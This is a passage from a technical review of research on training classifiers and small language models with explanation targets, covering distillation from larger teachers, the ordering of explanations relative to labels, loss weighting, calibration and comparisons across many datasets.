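The margin of error is about one point in each case. For the shapes, there was no clear difference between using descriptions as a bottleneck and using them only as a target. This suggests that the bottleneck had helped mainly by improving the encoder, at least on this task. For the birds, the bottleneck did worse than no language, while the auxiliary target raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

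The bottleneck probably failed on birds because it was trained on too little text to describe them well. Some of its descriptions were ungrammatical or gave the wrong colour, and the classifier relied on them alone. The auxiliary target avoided this problem and needed less text. Most of its benefit came from the first 20 descriptions per species, whereas the bottleneck needed many more to approach the accuracy of a classifier trained without language. Classifying without the text was also up to 50 times faster.

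Mu and colleagues altered the descriptions to find out which parts mattered.

| Change to the descriptions | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Only colour words, or everything except colour words | Less benefit than the full text | Less benefit than the full text |
| Words in random order | Little effect | Less benefit |
| Descriptions swapped between classes | Lower accuracy | No worse than without language |

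Swapping the descriptions removed the benefit, as shuffling the outputs did for Caruana, so the benefit depended on the connection between text and pictures. Word order may matter for birds because mixing up the words in "red belly and brown feathers" makes it unclear which part is red. For the shapes, Mu and colleagues suggest that the network could often infer the spatial relation from the pictures once the shapes were identified.

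The workers who described the birds picked out visible features, such as the colour of the belly, that also distinguish unfamiliar species. They did not say why a photograph belonged to a species, so their descriptions are not explanations in the strict sense. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a list of attributes would probably work about as well. They see the advantage of language as mainly practical, because people can describe a bird without first agreeing on which attributes to record.

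### Why the e-SNLI explanations made no difference

The simplest reason is that e-SNLI already had half a million labelled pairs of the same kind as the test pairs. Explanations can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but this matters little when it already has plenty. The bird task, by contrast, had only 100 training species and a single photograph of each new one. BabbleLabble also fits this pattern. Its 30 explanations were much more useful than a few dozen labels, but training on enough labels gave better results in all three tasks.

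Retrieved explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on e-SNLI even with only 5,000 training pairs, which counts against this reason. However, that experiment used explanations as inputs and started from a pretrained model. Camburu and colleagues reported the original comparison, with explanations as targets, only for the full e-SNLI dataset. Repeating it on small samples would be a better test.

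The wording of the explanations may also be to blame. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, point out that explanations tend to take a different form for each label, so a network can infer the label from the form without using the content. This link between form and label makes explanations less useful as targets, especially for Camburu and colleagues' decoder, which was given the label and could predict much of the typical phrasing from it.

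Some of the explanations' content can also be predicted without comparing the two sentences. In one pair, the first sentence is about a baby who wants to play with a guitar, and the second is "A blonde baby". The explanation, "Not all babies are blonde", can be predicted almost entirely from the second sentence. The annotation rules encouraged such explanations by letting workers highlight words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair.

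Camburu and colleagues had expected explanations to be much harder than labels to guess from the second sentence alone. Given only that sentence, their network got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations. Yu, Cristea and colleagues (2022), in *INTERACTION*, repeated the test with a Transformer, a more capable kind of network, which produced about 43 correct explanations out of 100 from the second sentence alone and 57 from both. Each team graded the explanations itself, so the scores are not strictly comparable between studies. But within the newer study, the network reached three quarters of its score with both sentences without seeing the first. Learning to explain these pairs apparently puts less pressure on a network to compare the sentences than the first study suggested.

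Formulaic descriptions can still be good targets. The program that described the shapes had a vocabulary of only 30 words, yet its descriptions worked well. They named the objects and the relation that defined the concept, so a network had to recognise these in the pictures to predict the descriptions.

Hase and Bansal raise a third possibility, that pretrained language models already have the knowledge an explanation would provide. The experiments with shapes offer some support for this. Descriptions raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the encoder was built on a network pretrained on photographs, and by 12.3 and 10.0 points with two kinds of encoder trained from scratch. But the pretrained network stayed fixed, so the descriptions could change only the layers on top of it, which may also be why the gain was smaller.

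Pretraining cannot explain the original e-SNLI result, because InferSent's sentence encoder learned from the labelled pairs themselves. It more plausibly explains the lack of an effect in T5 and RoBERTa. Of the three reasons, only the large number of labels applies equally well to the 2018 classifier and to T5, though the predictable content of the explanations probably contributed in both cases.

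### What changed after these experiments

The accuracies above are mainly of historical interest. In 2020, T5 scored more than eight points higher on e-SNLI than the 2018 classifiers, a far larger difference than any effect of explanations in either study. Training on explanations may affect newer models more or less than it affected a recurrent network or a small image encoder.

By 2022, Hase and Bansal knew of three ways that free-text explanations had improved results on language tasks, all of which used the explanations as inputs. One added the same set of explanations to every case, one retrieved explanations from the training data, and one put a few explained examples into the prompt of a language model with 280 billion parameters. But when Hase and Bansal adapted the retrieval method to TACRED and SemEval, it did no better than a classifier without explanations. They considered explanations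 unpromising as targets at the time, but recommended that researchers not rule them out.

Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, concluded that human explanations can reduce the amount of data a model needs and improve its performance on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The benefit can depend on how the model learns from the explanations. On MultiRC, T5 had done slightly worse with explanations than without, but Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, gained 3 per cent in accuracy by adapting training to the properties of human explanations.

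Explanations also became cheaper. Camburu and colleagues needed more than 6,000 workers to write explanations for one dataset, but a large language model can now write them for a new dataset without annotators.

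## Small language models trained on explanations written by larger ones

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs used to be labels or probabilities. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups added the teacher's explanations.

Hsieh and colleagues point out that a model with 175 billion parameters needs at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than most product teams can afford. They therefore wanted a small model that does one task well.

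### Distilling step by step

The teacher was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. For each task, the prompt contained about ten solved examples, each with an explanation and an answer, followed by a new input. PaLM then wrote an explanation and an answer for that input. For example, when asked how much more carpet someone needs for an 11-by-15-foot room if she already has 16 square feet, PaLM can write that the area is 11 × 15 and then answer (11 × 15) − 16.

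The student models were versions of T5 with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. A prefix determines whether they write a label or an explanation. In use, they receive only the label prefix, so they take no longer to answer than models trained only on labels.

Hsieh and colleagues used four datasets. Two of them, e-SNLI and the deliberately difficult ANLI, consist of sentence pairs like those in the earlier experiments. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems. The table shows the smallest student's accuracy after training on all the human labels.

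| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Separate-output, PaLM's explanations | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Separate-output, explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| Explain-before, PaLM's explanations | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Separate-output training improved accuracy on all four datasets by 1.1 to 6 points. Explain-before training used the same explanations but did slightly worse than label-only training on ANLI and CommonsenseQA. The training method can therefore matter as much as the content of the explanations.

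The savings in data look more impressive than the gains in accuracy. A student trained with explanations needed 12.5 per cent of e-SNLI, 25 per cent of ANLI, 75 per cent of CommonsenseQA and 80 per cent of SVAMP to outperform a label-only student trained on the full dataset. The saving was largest on e-SNLI, which has by far the most labels. With so many labels, accuracy hardly rises as more are added, so even a one-point gain in accuracy can correspond to a large saving in data.

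Hsieh and colleagues also emphasise that a student with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM on ANLI after training on 80 per cent of the data. This result alone shows little about the effect of explanations, because the student was trained specifically for the task while PaLM had seen only a few examples. More relevantly, a student of the same size trained only on labels struggled to match PaLM even with all the data.

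The gain on e-SNLI contrasts with the null result of Camburu and colleagues, who used the same sentence pairs. The results may differ because T5 was already a capable language model, because its explanation task did not reveal the label, or because a single teacher probably writes more uniformly than 6,325 crowd workers. Training the same student on the workers' explanations would show whether it matters who writes them.

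### Moving the explanation behind the label

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace studied what the student learns from this kind of training. Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and generated an explanation of the answer. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all with fewer than about two billion parameters.

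The datasets were CommonsenseQA, with five options per question; OpenbookQA, with four options and questions about elementary science; and QuaRel, with two options and questions about physical comparisons. One QuaRel question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The teacher's explanation was that bodybuilders are typically stronger, which could help them throw faster.

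The table gives the average accuracy of the three students for each training target.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Explanation, then label | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Label, then explanation | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Shuffled explanation, then label | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Label, then shuffled explanation | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
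| Label, then 15 key tokens | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Label, then the same tokens shuffled | 72.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

Explain-after training did better than explain-before training for every student on every dataset. It beat label-only training by 4.1 to 15.7 points. Because the student gives the label before the explanation, the explanation can't influence the label, so the benefit must lie in the student's weights.

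Wadhwa and colleagues looked for signs of a better shared representation inside the GPT-2 students. They used the features at each layer to estimate the probability the network assigned to the correct label. In explain-after students, this probability exceeded 0.6 from layer 32 onwards in 80 per cent of cases. Explain-before students reached that point at layer 39 and label-only students at layer 44. The comparison includes only questions that all three kinds of student answered correctly, so it cannot explain the difference in accuracy, but it is consistent with that idea of a better representation.

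Explain-before training may have performed poorly partly because of how the teacher wrote its explanations. Its explanation of the baseball question opens with "The answer is B because". A student trained to write such an explanation before the label still gives its answer before any reasons. Explanations that state the answer only at the end would be a fairer test of whether reasoning first helps.

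### Shuffled words and key words

Wadhwa and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each explanation. When the explanation came after the label, shuffling lowered accuracy by about one point on average. When it came before the label, accuracy fell much further, reaching 32.9 per cent on QuaRel, where random guessing between two options would give 50. The students must often have failed to produce a valid answer, so the drop does not cleanly measure how much they depended on the reasoning.

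The published example of a shuffled explanation is almost the original sentence backwards, so most neighbouring words are still next to each other. If that is typical, the shuffling test removed the grammar but kept much of the local structure, which makes it a slightly weaker test.

They also replaced a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol. When the explanation came after the label, students still did better than label-only students until more than about 60 per cent of the tokens were masked, and equally well beyond that. When the explanation came first, masking 60 per cent made students worse than label-only students. Some of the students trained this way generated mask symbols until they reached the maximum length.

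To find the tokens that mattered, Wadhwa and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write the explanation before the label and calculated how strongly each token influenced the label. They kept the 15 most influential tokens from each explanation, which had 36 on average. In the baseball example, the words they kept include "bodybuilders", "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Students trained to write only these tokens after the label did about as well as those trained on full explanations, even when the tokens were in random order.

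Words chosen by people helped the students less than words chosen automatically. For QuaRel, paid annotators marked up to 15 words per explanation that they considered necessary to answer the question. With these words, the students averaged 73.4 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent with automatically chosen tokens and 69.8 per cent with labels alone. The annotators had picked only 59 per cent of the automatically chosen tokens, so their lists may have left out too much.

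The last row of the table shows whether any words related to the answer would work as targets. Wadhwa and colleagues used the 15 words closest to the correct answer in word2vec, a system that places words used in similar contexts near one another. These words gave no overall improvement, so a useful target apparently has to connect the answer to the particular question.

### Reasoning or associations

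In these experiments, the students could get the same benefit from learning that a question about pitching and bodybuilders goes with "strength", "throw" and "faster" as from learning an argument. This fits the earlier evidence from agents that explanation targets work through the shared representation. "Useful associations" therefore describes what the students learned better than "reasoning" does, though the associations include real knowledge about the subject.

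This conclusion may not extend to tasks with several dependent steps. Most of the questions need one or two facts, which a list of words can convey. An unordered list of numbers and signs would not show how to calculate 11 × 15 − 16. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test arithmetic, and they limit their conclusions to English question-answering datasets.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Wadhwa and colleagues left most training settings at their defaults because they wanted only relative comparisons. On OpenbookQA, the label-only versions of Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B scored below GPT-2, an older model, which suggests that these settings did not suit label-only training. Training on explanations may have partly made up for the poor settings. With 500 test questions, differences of one or two points between variants could be due to chance.

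*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compares language models trained to rate conversations with and without explanations. Real explanations worked best, but even random dictionary words gave better results than no explanation. Words that kept some association with the rating did better than words drawn from all the explanations together. Part of the benefit may therefore come from regularisation, in which the extra task makes it harder for the model to memorise the training data. The earlier word2vec control showed no such effect, so the effect probably depends on the task and the training settings.

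A teacher doesn't need to write sentences if key words are enough. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation* (2024) uses a teacher model trained on the task, and the student learns to predict both the label and the input words that most influenced the teacher's decision. The loss has the same form as that of Hsieh and colleagues. These words show which parts of the input matter, but they cannot supply a fact such as the link between muscles and throwing.

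### Joint training on recordings of speech

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training on explanations with label-only training in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*. Their models classify a speaker from a recording as healthy or cognitively impaired, with a separate category for mild impairment in most datasets. The teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the recording and the correct label and described the evidence, such as repetitions or difficulty finding words.

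The students were two seven-billion-parameter speech models, Kimi-Audio and SALMONN. As in the design of Xu and colleagues, a small classifier predicts the category from the network's state at the last input token. The two losses have equal weights. The table shows the average accuracy over five seeds.

| Recordings | Kimi-Audio, labels only | Kimi-Audio, joint | SALMONN, labels only | SALMONN, joint |
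|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, describing a picture | 75.4% | 89.3% | 81.5% | 88.2% |
| Chinese, various tasks | 81.0% | 85.7% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Chinese, naming animals | 53.0% | 55.3% | 46.9% | 46.2% |
| Chinese, describing a family party | 50.7% | 50.7% | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| Chinese, describing a kitchen scene | 50.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% | 52.8% |
| Chinese, talking about oneself | 62.6% | 63.8% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
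| Average | 62.2% | 66.6% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

Kimi-Audio's average rose by 4.4 points, but about half of the total gain came from the English recordings, where the version trained only on labels was unusually weak. It scored 75.4 per cent, below SALMONN and even below a text model that read automatic transcripts, which scored 80.2 per cent. Joint training may have made up for a poor training run more than it added knowledge about speech. Over the five Chinese conditions, the average gain was 2.6 points. The last four rows of individual results come from the same 52 test speakers, so each speaker accounts for almost two points.

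The results for SALMONN, an English model, fit what the theory predicts for explanations that a model cannot learn. Joint training improved its accuracy by 6.7 points on English recordings. On Chinese recordings, where it had to learn Chinese explanations, its accuracy fell in four of five conditions, and its explanations contained few or none of the clinically relevant keywords in the teacher's text. The multilingual Kimi-Audio learned to write explanations in both languages and did not lose accuracy in any condition.

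Cui and colleagues also trained the models only to write explanations and inferred the category from the text. Accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent for Kimi-Audio and 47.1 per cent for SALMONN, so the models still needed the label loss. They suggest that the explanations act as regularisation by drawing attention to relevant characteristics of speech. They did not test this with a control that used explanations from other speakers.

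How developers choose the final version of a student can also affect such comparisons. Cui and colleagues kept the version with the best label accuracy on held-out data for both joint and label-only training. Hsieh and colleagues used the validation loss, which may favour a version that writes explanations well over one that classifies well. *Reason2Decide* (2025), a study of clinical decisions, therefore includes two versions of Hsieh and colleagues' method, one chosen by loss and one by label performance, alongside a label-only baseline.

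### When label-only training is as accurate

Tables of data are a harder case for explanations. In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict loan defaults, people's occupations and diamond prices from rows of features. They used explain-before training with two kinds of explanations. In the standard version, a teacher explained the correct answer freely. In their own version, the teacher also saw statistics for the whole dataset and 16 similar cases, and had to follow a fixed structure.

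| Student | Training | Loan defaults (F1) | Occupation (average F1) | Diamond price (error in dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Labels only | 28.3 | 51.3 | 1,101 |
| | Free explanations | 19.9 | 46.8 | 1,202 |
| | Structured explanations | 25.1 | 54.2 | 1,532 |
| Qwen3-8B | Labels only | 19.0 | 53.0 | 1,682 |
| | Free explanations | 23.7 | 51.9 | 1,318 |
| | Structured explanations | 26.3 | 55.6 | 1,317 |
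| Gemma 3-12B | Labels only | 28.1 | 58.7 | 689 |
| | Free explanations | 20.0 | 44.8 | 1,152 |
| | Structured explanations | 25.7 | 56.1 | 946 |

Training on labels alone did better than training on free-form explanations in seven of nine comparisons, and better than training on structured explanations in five. The students had to write their reasoning before answering, so these losses may come from mistakes in what they wrote rather than from worse features. Training them to produce the label and the same explanations as separate outputs might do better.

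The experiments also show that giving the teacher more information can make its explanations worse training targets. When the teacher received the statistics and similar cases but no fixed structure, it wrote, for example, that the most similar past cases mostly had a certain label. The student never receives those cases, so it cannot learn from the row why this is true. On the occupation task, these explanations led to scores of 47.1 to 50.3, compared with 54.2 to 56.1 for the structured ones. The structure required the teacher to name the features the similar cases shared, which the student can find in its input.

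These mixed results are less surprising in view of the larger comparisons, over 18 tasks and 34 datasets, in which explanations often lowered accuracy.

### Losing the ability to explain

Models trained only on labels can also perform poorly when asked to explain their answers, a weakness that their accuracy on direct answers does not show. After label-only training, Gemma 3-12B scored 58.7 on the occupation task when it answered directly, but 49.0 when Liang and colleagues asked it to explain its answers. That was slightly below the 50.3 it had scored before any training on the task. In many cases, the label-only models ignored the request or produced malformed text. One explanation treated a qualification as an occupation, stating that a person with a master's degree was probably a student.

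In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed a more extreme version. They trained Llama 3.1-8B with a classifier on top and no loss for its text. Agreement between its written answers and its classifier's declined from the start. After the eleventh pass through the data, it could hardly write and produced strings of meaningless syllables.

Their remedy, CLSGen, adds the explanation loss to the classification loss. Its classifier works like that of Cui and colleagues, and the model also writes an explanation followed by a label in words. On two tasks that involved predicting deaths after hospital discharge and one that involved checking medical claims, 97.6 to 100 per cent of the texts had the required format. When another language model inferred the label from the explanation alone, its answer matched the written label in more than 95 per cent of cases on every task.

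The classifier and the text can still disagree. On the hospital tasks, their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. An explanation may therefore justify a written label that differs from the classifier's decision.

On the main measure, how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, CLSGen also did better than Llama without training and slightly or clearly better than a small conventional network. The main results do not include Llama trained on labels alone, so they are not evidence that the explanations improved classification. Preserving a model's ability to explain is a separate benefit, which matters to a doctor who wants a reason for a prediction but not when users need only the label.

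### Keeping only explanations that reach the right answer

A teacher model sometimes gives a plausible argument for a wrong answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to keep an example only if the teacher's answer matches the correct label. This removes many bad explanations, but it also removes the questions that are hard for the teacher.

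Yoon and colleagues published figures that show how much this can change a dataset. Their teacher had up to five attempts at each case, and they kept the first attempt with the right answer and format. These are the results for the held-out part of their 30-day hospital data:

| | Patients who survived | Patients who died | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 7,203 | 302 | 4.0% |
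| After selection | 7,102 | 164 | 2.3% |

Selection removed 46 per cent of the patients who died but only 1.4 per cent of the survivors. A student trained on the remaining data gets few examples of the cases it most needs to recognise, and those are probably the more obvious ones. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the loss but point out that some of the removed cases may be better left out. If a healthy patient dies in a car crash on the way home, nothing in the hospital notes could have predicted it, and an explanation that linked the death to the notes would teach the student something false.

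A correct answer does not guarantee a correct explanation. On a question with two options, a teacher that guesses at random has a 97 per cent chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Allowing more attempts keeps more examples in the training set, but also more explanations that reached the right answer by luck.

Many researchers, including Wadhwa, Cui, Liang and their colleagues, avoid losing examples by giving the teacher the correct answer in advance. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) also gives the answer to the teacher for its distillation baseline, and allows it two attempts to produce a text in the right format. A teacher that is given the label can invent a justification for it, even if the label is wrong. Xu and colleagues gave their teacher the label but told it not to use "yes", "no" or similar words in the explanation, so that the text could not simply repeat the answer.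 Cui and colleagues had neurologists check their teacher's explanations against the recordings. The neurologists, who were not told the correct labels, gave the explanations an average rating of 4.70 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence.

Developers can also use selection to pick the most useful of several correct explanations. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) explicitly aims to find a subset that produces a better student than the full collection does. But *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026) points out that removing an explanation differs from giving it less weight. If developers remove the whole example, the student also loses the label.

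If developers drop examples whose explanations they reject, the label-only baseline should use the same selected examples. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from the selection instead of the explanations. A second baseline trained on all the labels would show whether the explanations improve accuracy enough to make up for the lost examples. Separate-output training can keep those examples, because the student can still learn a case's label when its explanation is rejected. This would keep all 302 deaths in Yoon and colleagues' data.

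## Comparisons over many tasks, where explanations often lower accuracy

Researchers who test explanations on three or four datasets may happen to pick tasks where explanations help. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, therefore used 18 datasets, and explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of them. Shi and colleagues collected 34 Chinese datasets and found that three of four ways of training on explanations did worse than label-only training.

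### Eighteen datasets with the explanation first

Zhu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 on one dataset at a time. The tasks included arithmetic word problems, science exam questions, judging the tone of reviews, sorting news by topic and recognising paraphrases. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training examples per dataset. It had up to ten attempts at each question, and the researchers kept only explanations that led to the correct answer.

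The model was trained to write an explanation before its answer. At test time, it answered each question ten times, with a new explanation each time, and the most frequent answer was counted.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also rose on two sets of science questions, but it fell on most other tasks. For example, it fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model has to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on customer reviews.

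Like other explain-before results, these do not isolate the effect of the training signal. A label-only model has to give the answer to a word problem at once, whereas a model that explains first can work it out step by step. Much of the gain in arithmetic probably comes from this difference. On SVAMP, one of the four arithmetic datasets, Hsieh and colleagues had gained at most 2.9 points from explanations, but their students only had to give a formula such as (11 × 15) − 16. With no calculation to do, label-only training was a much stronger baseline.

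Many of the losses also arise while the model is writing its explanation, a step that a label-only model skips. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 cases that the label-only model got right and the explaining model got wrong. In 75 of them, the explanation was illogical or missed the point. In 23 it only restated the problem, and in the remaining two the answer contradicted the explanation. In one case, the model had to name the topic of the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" It wrote that the question was about a position and therefore about an "entity", but the correct category was "human beings".

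On three of the datasets where accuracy had fallen, Zhu and colleagues replaced every explanation with 32 to 55 meaningless placeholders. Accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level, so the content of the explanations had caused the drop, not the longer output.

### Confidence and accuracy

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 are right. Their measure of confidence was the share of the ten sampled answers that agreed with the final one.

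They then sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 95 per cent confident in 60 of them, and 80 per cent of those are right. It is 65 per cent confident in the other 40, and 60 per cent of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

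Models trained with explanations had a lower ECE than label-only models on 12 of the 18 datasets. The table gives the average for the five datasets with the largest improvement, which are the four arithmetic ones and the harder set of science questions.

| Model | ECE when answering directly | ECE when explaining first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After training on the task | 0.506 | 0.059 |

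Label-only training made the model badly overconfident on these tasks, and training with explanations avoided this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short answers can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, while an explanation gives it more to learn.

Across the datasets, changes in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of 0.97. Part of this follows from how ECE is defined. If a model gives the same answer all ten times, its confidence is always 100 per cent and its ECE equals its error rate, so improving its accuracy also improves its calibration. But the definition cannot explain all of the correlation, since the fitted line predicts an improvement in ECE of about 0.05 even when accuracy stays the same. By that line, calibration gets worse only when accuracy falls by more than six points.

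The confidence of these models depends on how much their explanations vary between attempts, so the improvement in calibration may disappear if a model trained on explanations answers without writing one.

### Which tasks gain

Zhu and colleagues suspected that explanations help more on harder tasks. They measured difficulty in three ways and compared each measure with the gain in accuracy.

| Measure of difficulty | Correlation with the gain |
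|---|---|
| Length of GPT-3.5's explanations | 0.00 |
| Length of explanations by LLaMA-2 before training | 0.71 |
| Errors after label-only training | 0.93 |

For the last measure, the fitted line in percentage points is

gain = 67.3 − 0.80 × label-only accuracy

The paper prints a plus sign, but its graph slopes downward. The line predicts a gain of 27 points where label-only training reaches 50 per cent accuracy, no difference at about 84 per cent, and a loss of nine points at 95 per cent. Results on two further datasets, one about film reviews and one about following a series of coin flips, were close to the line.

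This is a handy rule of thumb, but the correlation of 0.93 makes the link look stronger than it is. Label-only accuracy appears on both sides, because the gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the label-only accuracy. Adding label-only accuracy to both sides gives

accuracy with explanations = 67.3 + 0.20 × label-only accuracy

Models trained with explanations tended to reach between about 67 and 87 per cent accuracy, however well label-only training did. If explanations brought accuracy on every task to a similar level, the correlation would be high regardless of why they did so.

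The length of the explanations avoids this problem, but the result depends on which model wrote them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have been trained on similar maths problems, which would distort the length of its explanations, so they added the measure based on LLaMA-2. Much of the correlation probably also comes from the four arithmetic datasets, where the gains were huge. The results may therefore show only that explanations help with tasks that require several steps of calculation, rather than with difficult tasks in general.

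### Other models, prompts and settings

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison to check whether their choice of model or explanations had caused the losses. On six datasets they trained Qwen-7B, the chat version of LLaMA-2 and a version with 13 billion parameters. With every model, explanations still lowered accuracy on some tasks. This also happened when two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, wrote the explanations.

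Two other people then wrote new prompts for GPT-3.5. The resulting explanations changed the size of the effects, but not whether accuracy on a task rose or fell. Training on several datasets at once did not change the direction of the effects either.

A search over learning rates and training lengths made more of a difference. With the best settings for each method, the accuracy loss on QQP shrank from 9.2 to 4.7 points, so about half of it came from poorly chosen settings. The gain on GSM8K stayed at 50.9 points. Zhu and colleagues ran this search on only three datasets, and smaller losses on some of the others might disappear with better settings.

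All the models in these checks are old. Zhu and colleagues did the work in January 2024, before developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Such models' explanations may mislead them less often.

### Answering directly after training on explanations

Shi and colleagues tested the training signal separately by having models trained on explanations give the label immediately, as the label-only models did.

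Their collection contains 252,507 explanations for 34 datasets and 11 kinds of task. Three large models first checked the labels, and people reviewed the disputed ones, because wrong labels led to long, incoherent explanations. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model then received the correct labels and wrote the explanations. Shi and colleagues gave the model no example explanations because these made its output longer and more uniform. They wanted varied wording, although learning theory gives some reason to expect that explanations in one consistent style are easier to learn.

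The students were Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues trained them on five kinds of task, one at a time: reading comprehension, recognising an author's stance, sorting texts by topic, Chinese linguistics, and reading comprehension that requires common sense. These tasks cover 15 of the 34 datasets. The researchers compared label-only training with explain-after training and two forms of separate-output training. The "mixed" form averages the loss over all label and explanation tokens together. The other form averages the loss separately for labels and explanations, then adds the two averages.

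The table gives the accuracy of direct answers, averaged over the five tasks and three seeds.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 73.39% | 80.55% | 88.51% | 91.38% |
| Explain-after | 68.09% | 75.44% | 84.42% | 89.88% |
| Mixed | 70.47% | 77.96% | 86.98% | 90.99% |
| Separately averaged | 77.03% | 83.49% | 88.81% | 91.78% |

Explain-after training did worse than label-only training for every model on every task. Separately averaged training did better in all 20 cases.

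Shi and colleagues also tried explain-before training, with the models writing explanations at inference time. Compared with label-only models, this lowered average accuracy by 12.1 points at 0.5B, 8.5 at 7B and 4.4 at 32B.

Models trained with separately averaged losses can answer directly or explain first, so the effect of writing an explanation can be measured without changing the weights. Explaining first lowered accuracy from 77.03 to 65.50 per cent for the 0.5B model, from 88.81 to 81.81 per cent for the 7B model and from 91.78 to 88.08 per cent for the 32B model. On these tasks, models could learn something useful from training on explanations and still be less accurate when they wrote one before answering.

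To find out why, annotators examined cases from two tasks in which the 7B model was right when it answered directly but wrong when it explained first. Most of the mistakes were misreadings rather than faulty logic. In one case, the model had to judge the stance of the comment "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk" on a ban on motorcycles and electric bikes. The model took this as support for riding on the sidewalk and concluded that the author opposed the ban. The word "support" was enough to get the label right, but the explanation covered the whole comment, so the model had more chances to misread it.

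### How a long explanation crowds out the label

Mixed and separately averaged training use the same labels and explanations, yet at 0.5B their results are 6.6 points apart. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the way the losses are averaged:

mixed loss = (sum of all label and explanation losses) / (number of all tokens)

separately averaged loss = (sum of label losses) / (number of label tokens) + (sum of explanation losses) / (number of explanation tokens)

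Suppose a label is one token long and its explanation has 99 tokens. The mixed loss weights all tokens equally, so the label gets 1 per cent of the weight. If L_task and L_explanation are both averages over tokens, this is the same as setting λ to 99. Adding the two averages with equal weight instead sets λ to 1, so the label counts as much as the whole explanation.

Suppose one change to the weights would raise the probability of the correct label from 50 to 80 per cent, which lowers the label loss by 0.47. Another change would slightly improve the explanation's wording and lower the loss of each explanation token by 0.01.

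| | Better label | Slightly better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the mixed loss | 0.0047 | 0.0099 |
| Reduction in the separately averaged loss | 0.47 | 0.01 |

With the mixed loss, a barely noticeable improvement in wording lowers the loss twice as much as a large improvement in the label. With separate averages, the better label lowers it 47 times as much as the better wording. Most of Shi and colleagues' explanations were probably longer than 99 tokens, so the label's share may often have been below 1 per cent.

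To test other weights, they multiplied the label loss by a coefficient between 0 and 1 and the explanation loss by 1 minus that coefficient. The table shows the average accuracy of direct answers.

| Label coefficient | Equivalent λ | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 75.60% | 81.65% | 88.09% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 77.17% | 83.67% | 88.72% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 76.71% | 83.07% | 88.60% |
| 1 (label-only) | 0 | 73.39% | 80.55% | 88.51% |

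Equal weights worked best for all three models. Each of these mixtures beat labels alone for the two smaller models, but at 7B a label coefficient of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Explanations can therefore help or harm the same model on the same data depending on λ, as we would expect from the theory of traces that a model class cannot fit. Models trained with a coefficient of 0 scored much lower, between 26 and 64 per cent, but they had been trained only to answer after an explanation.

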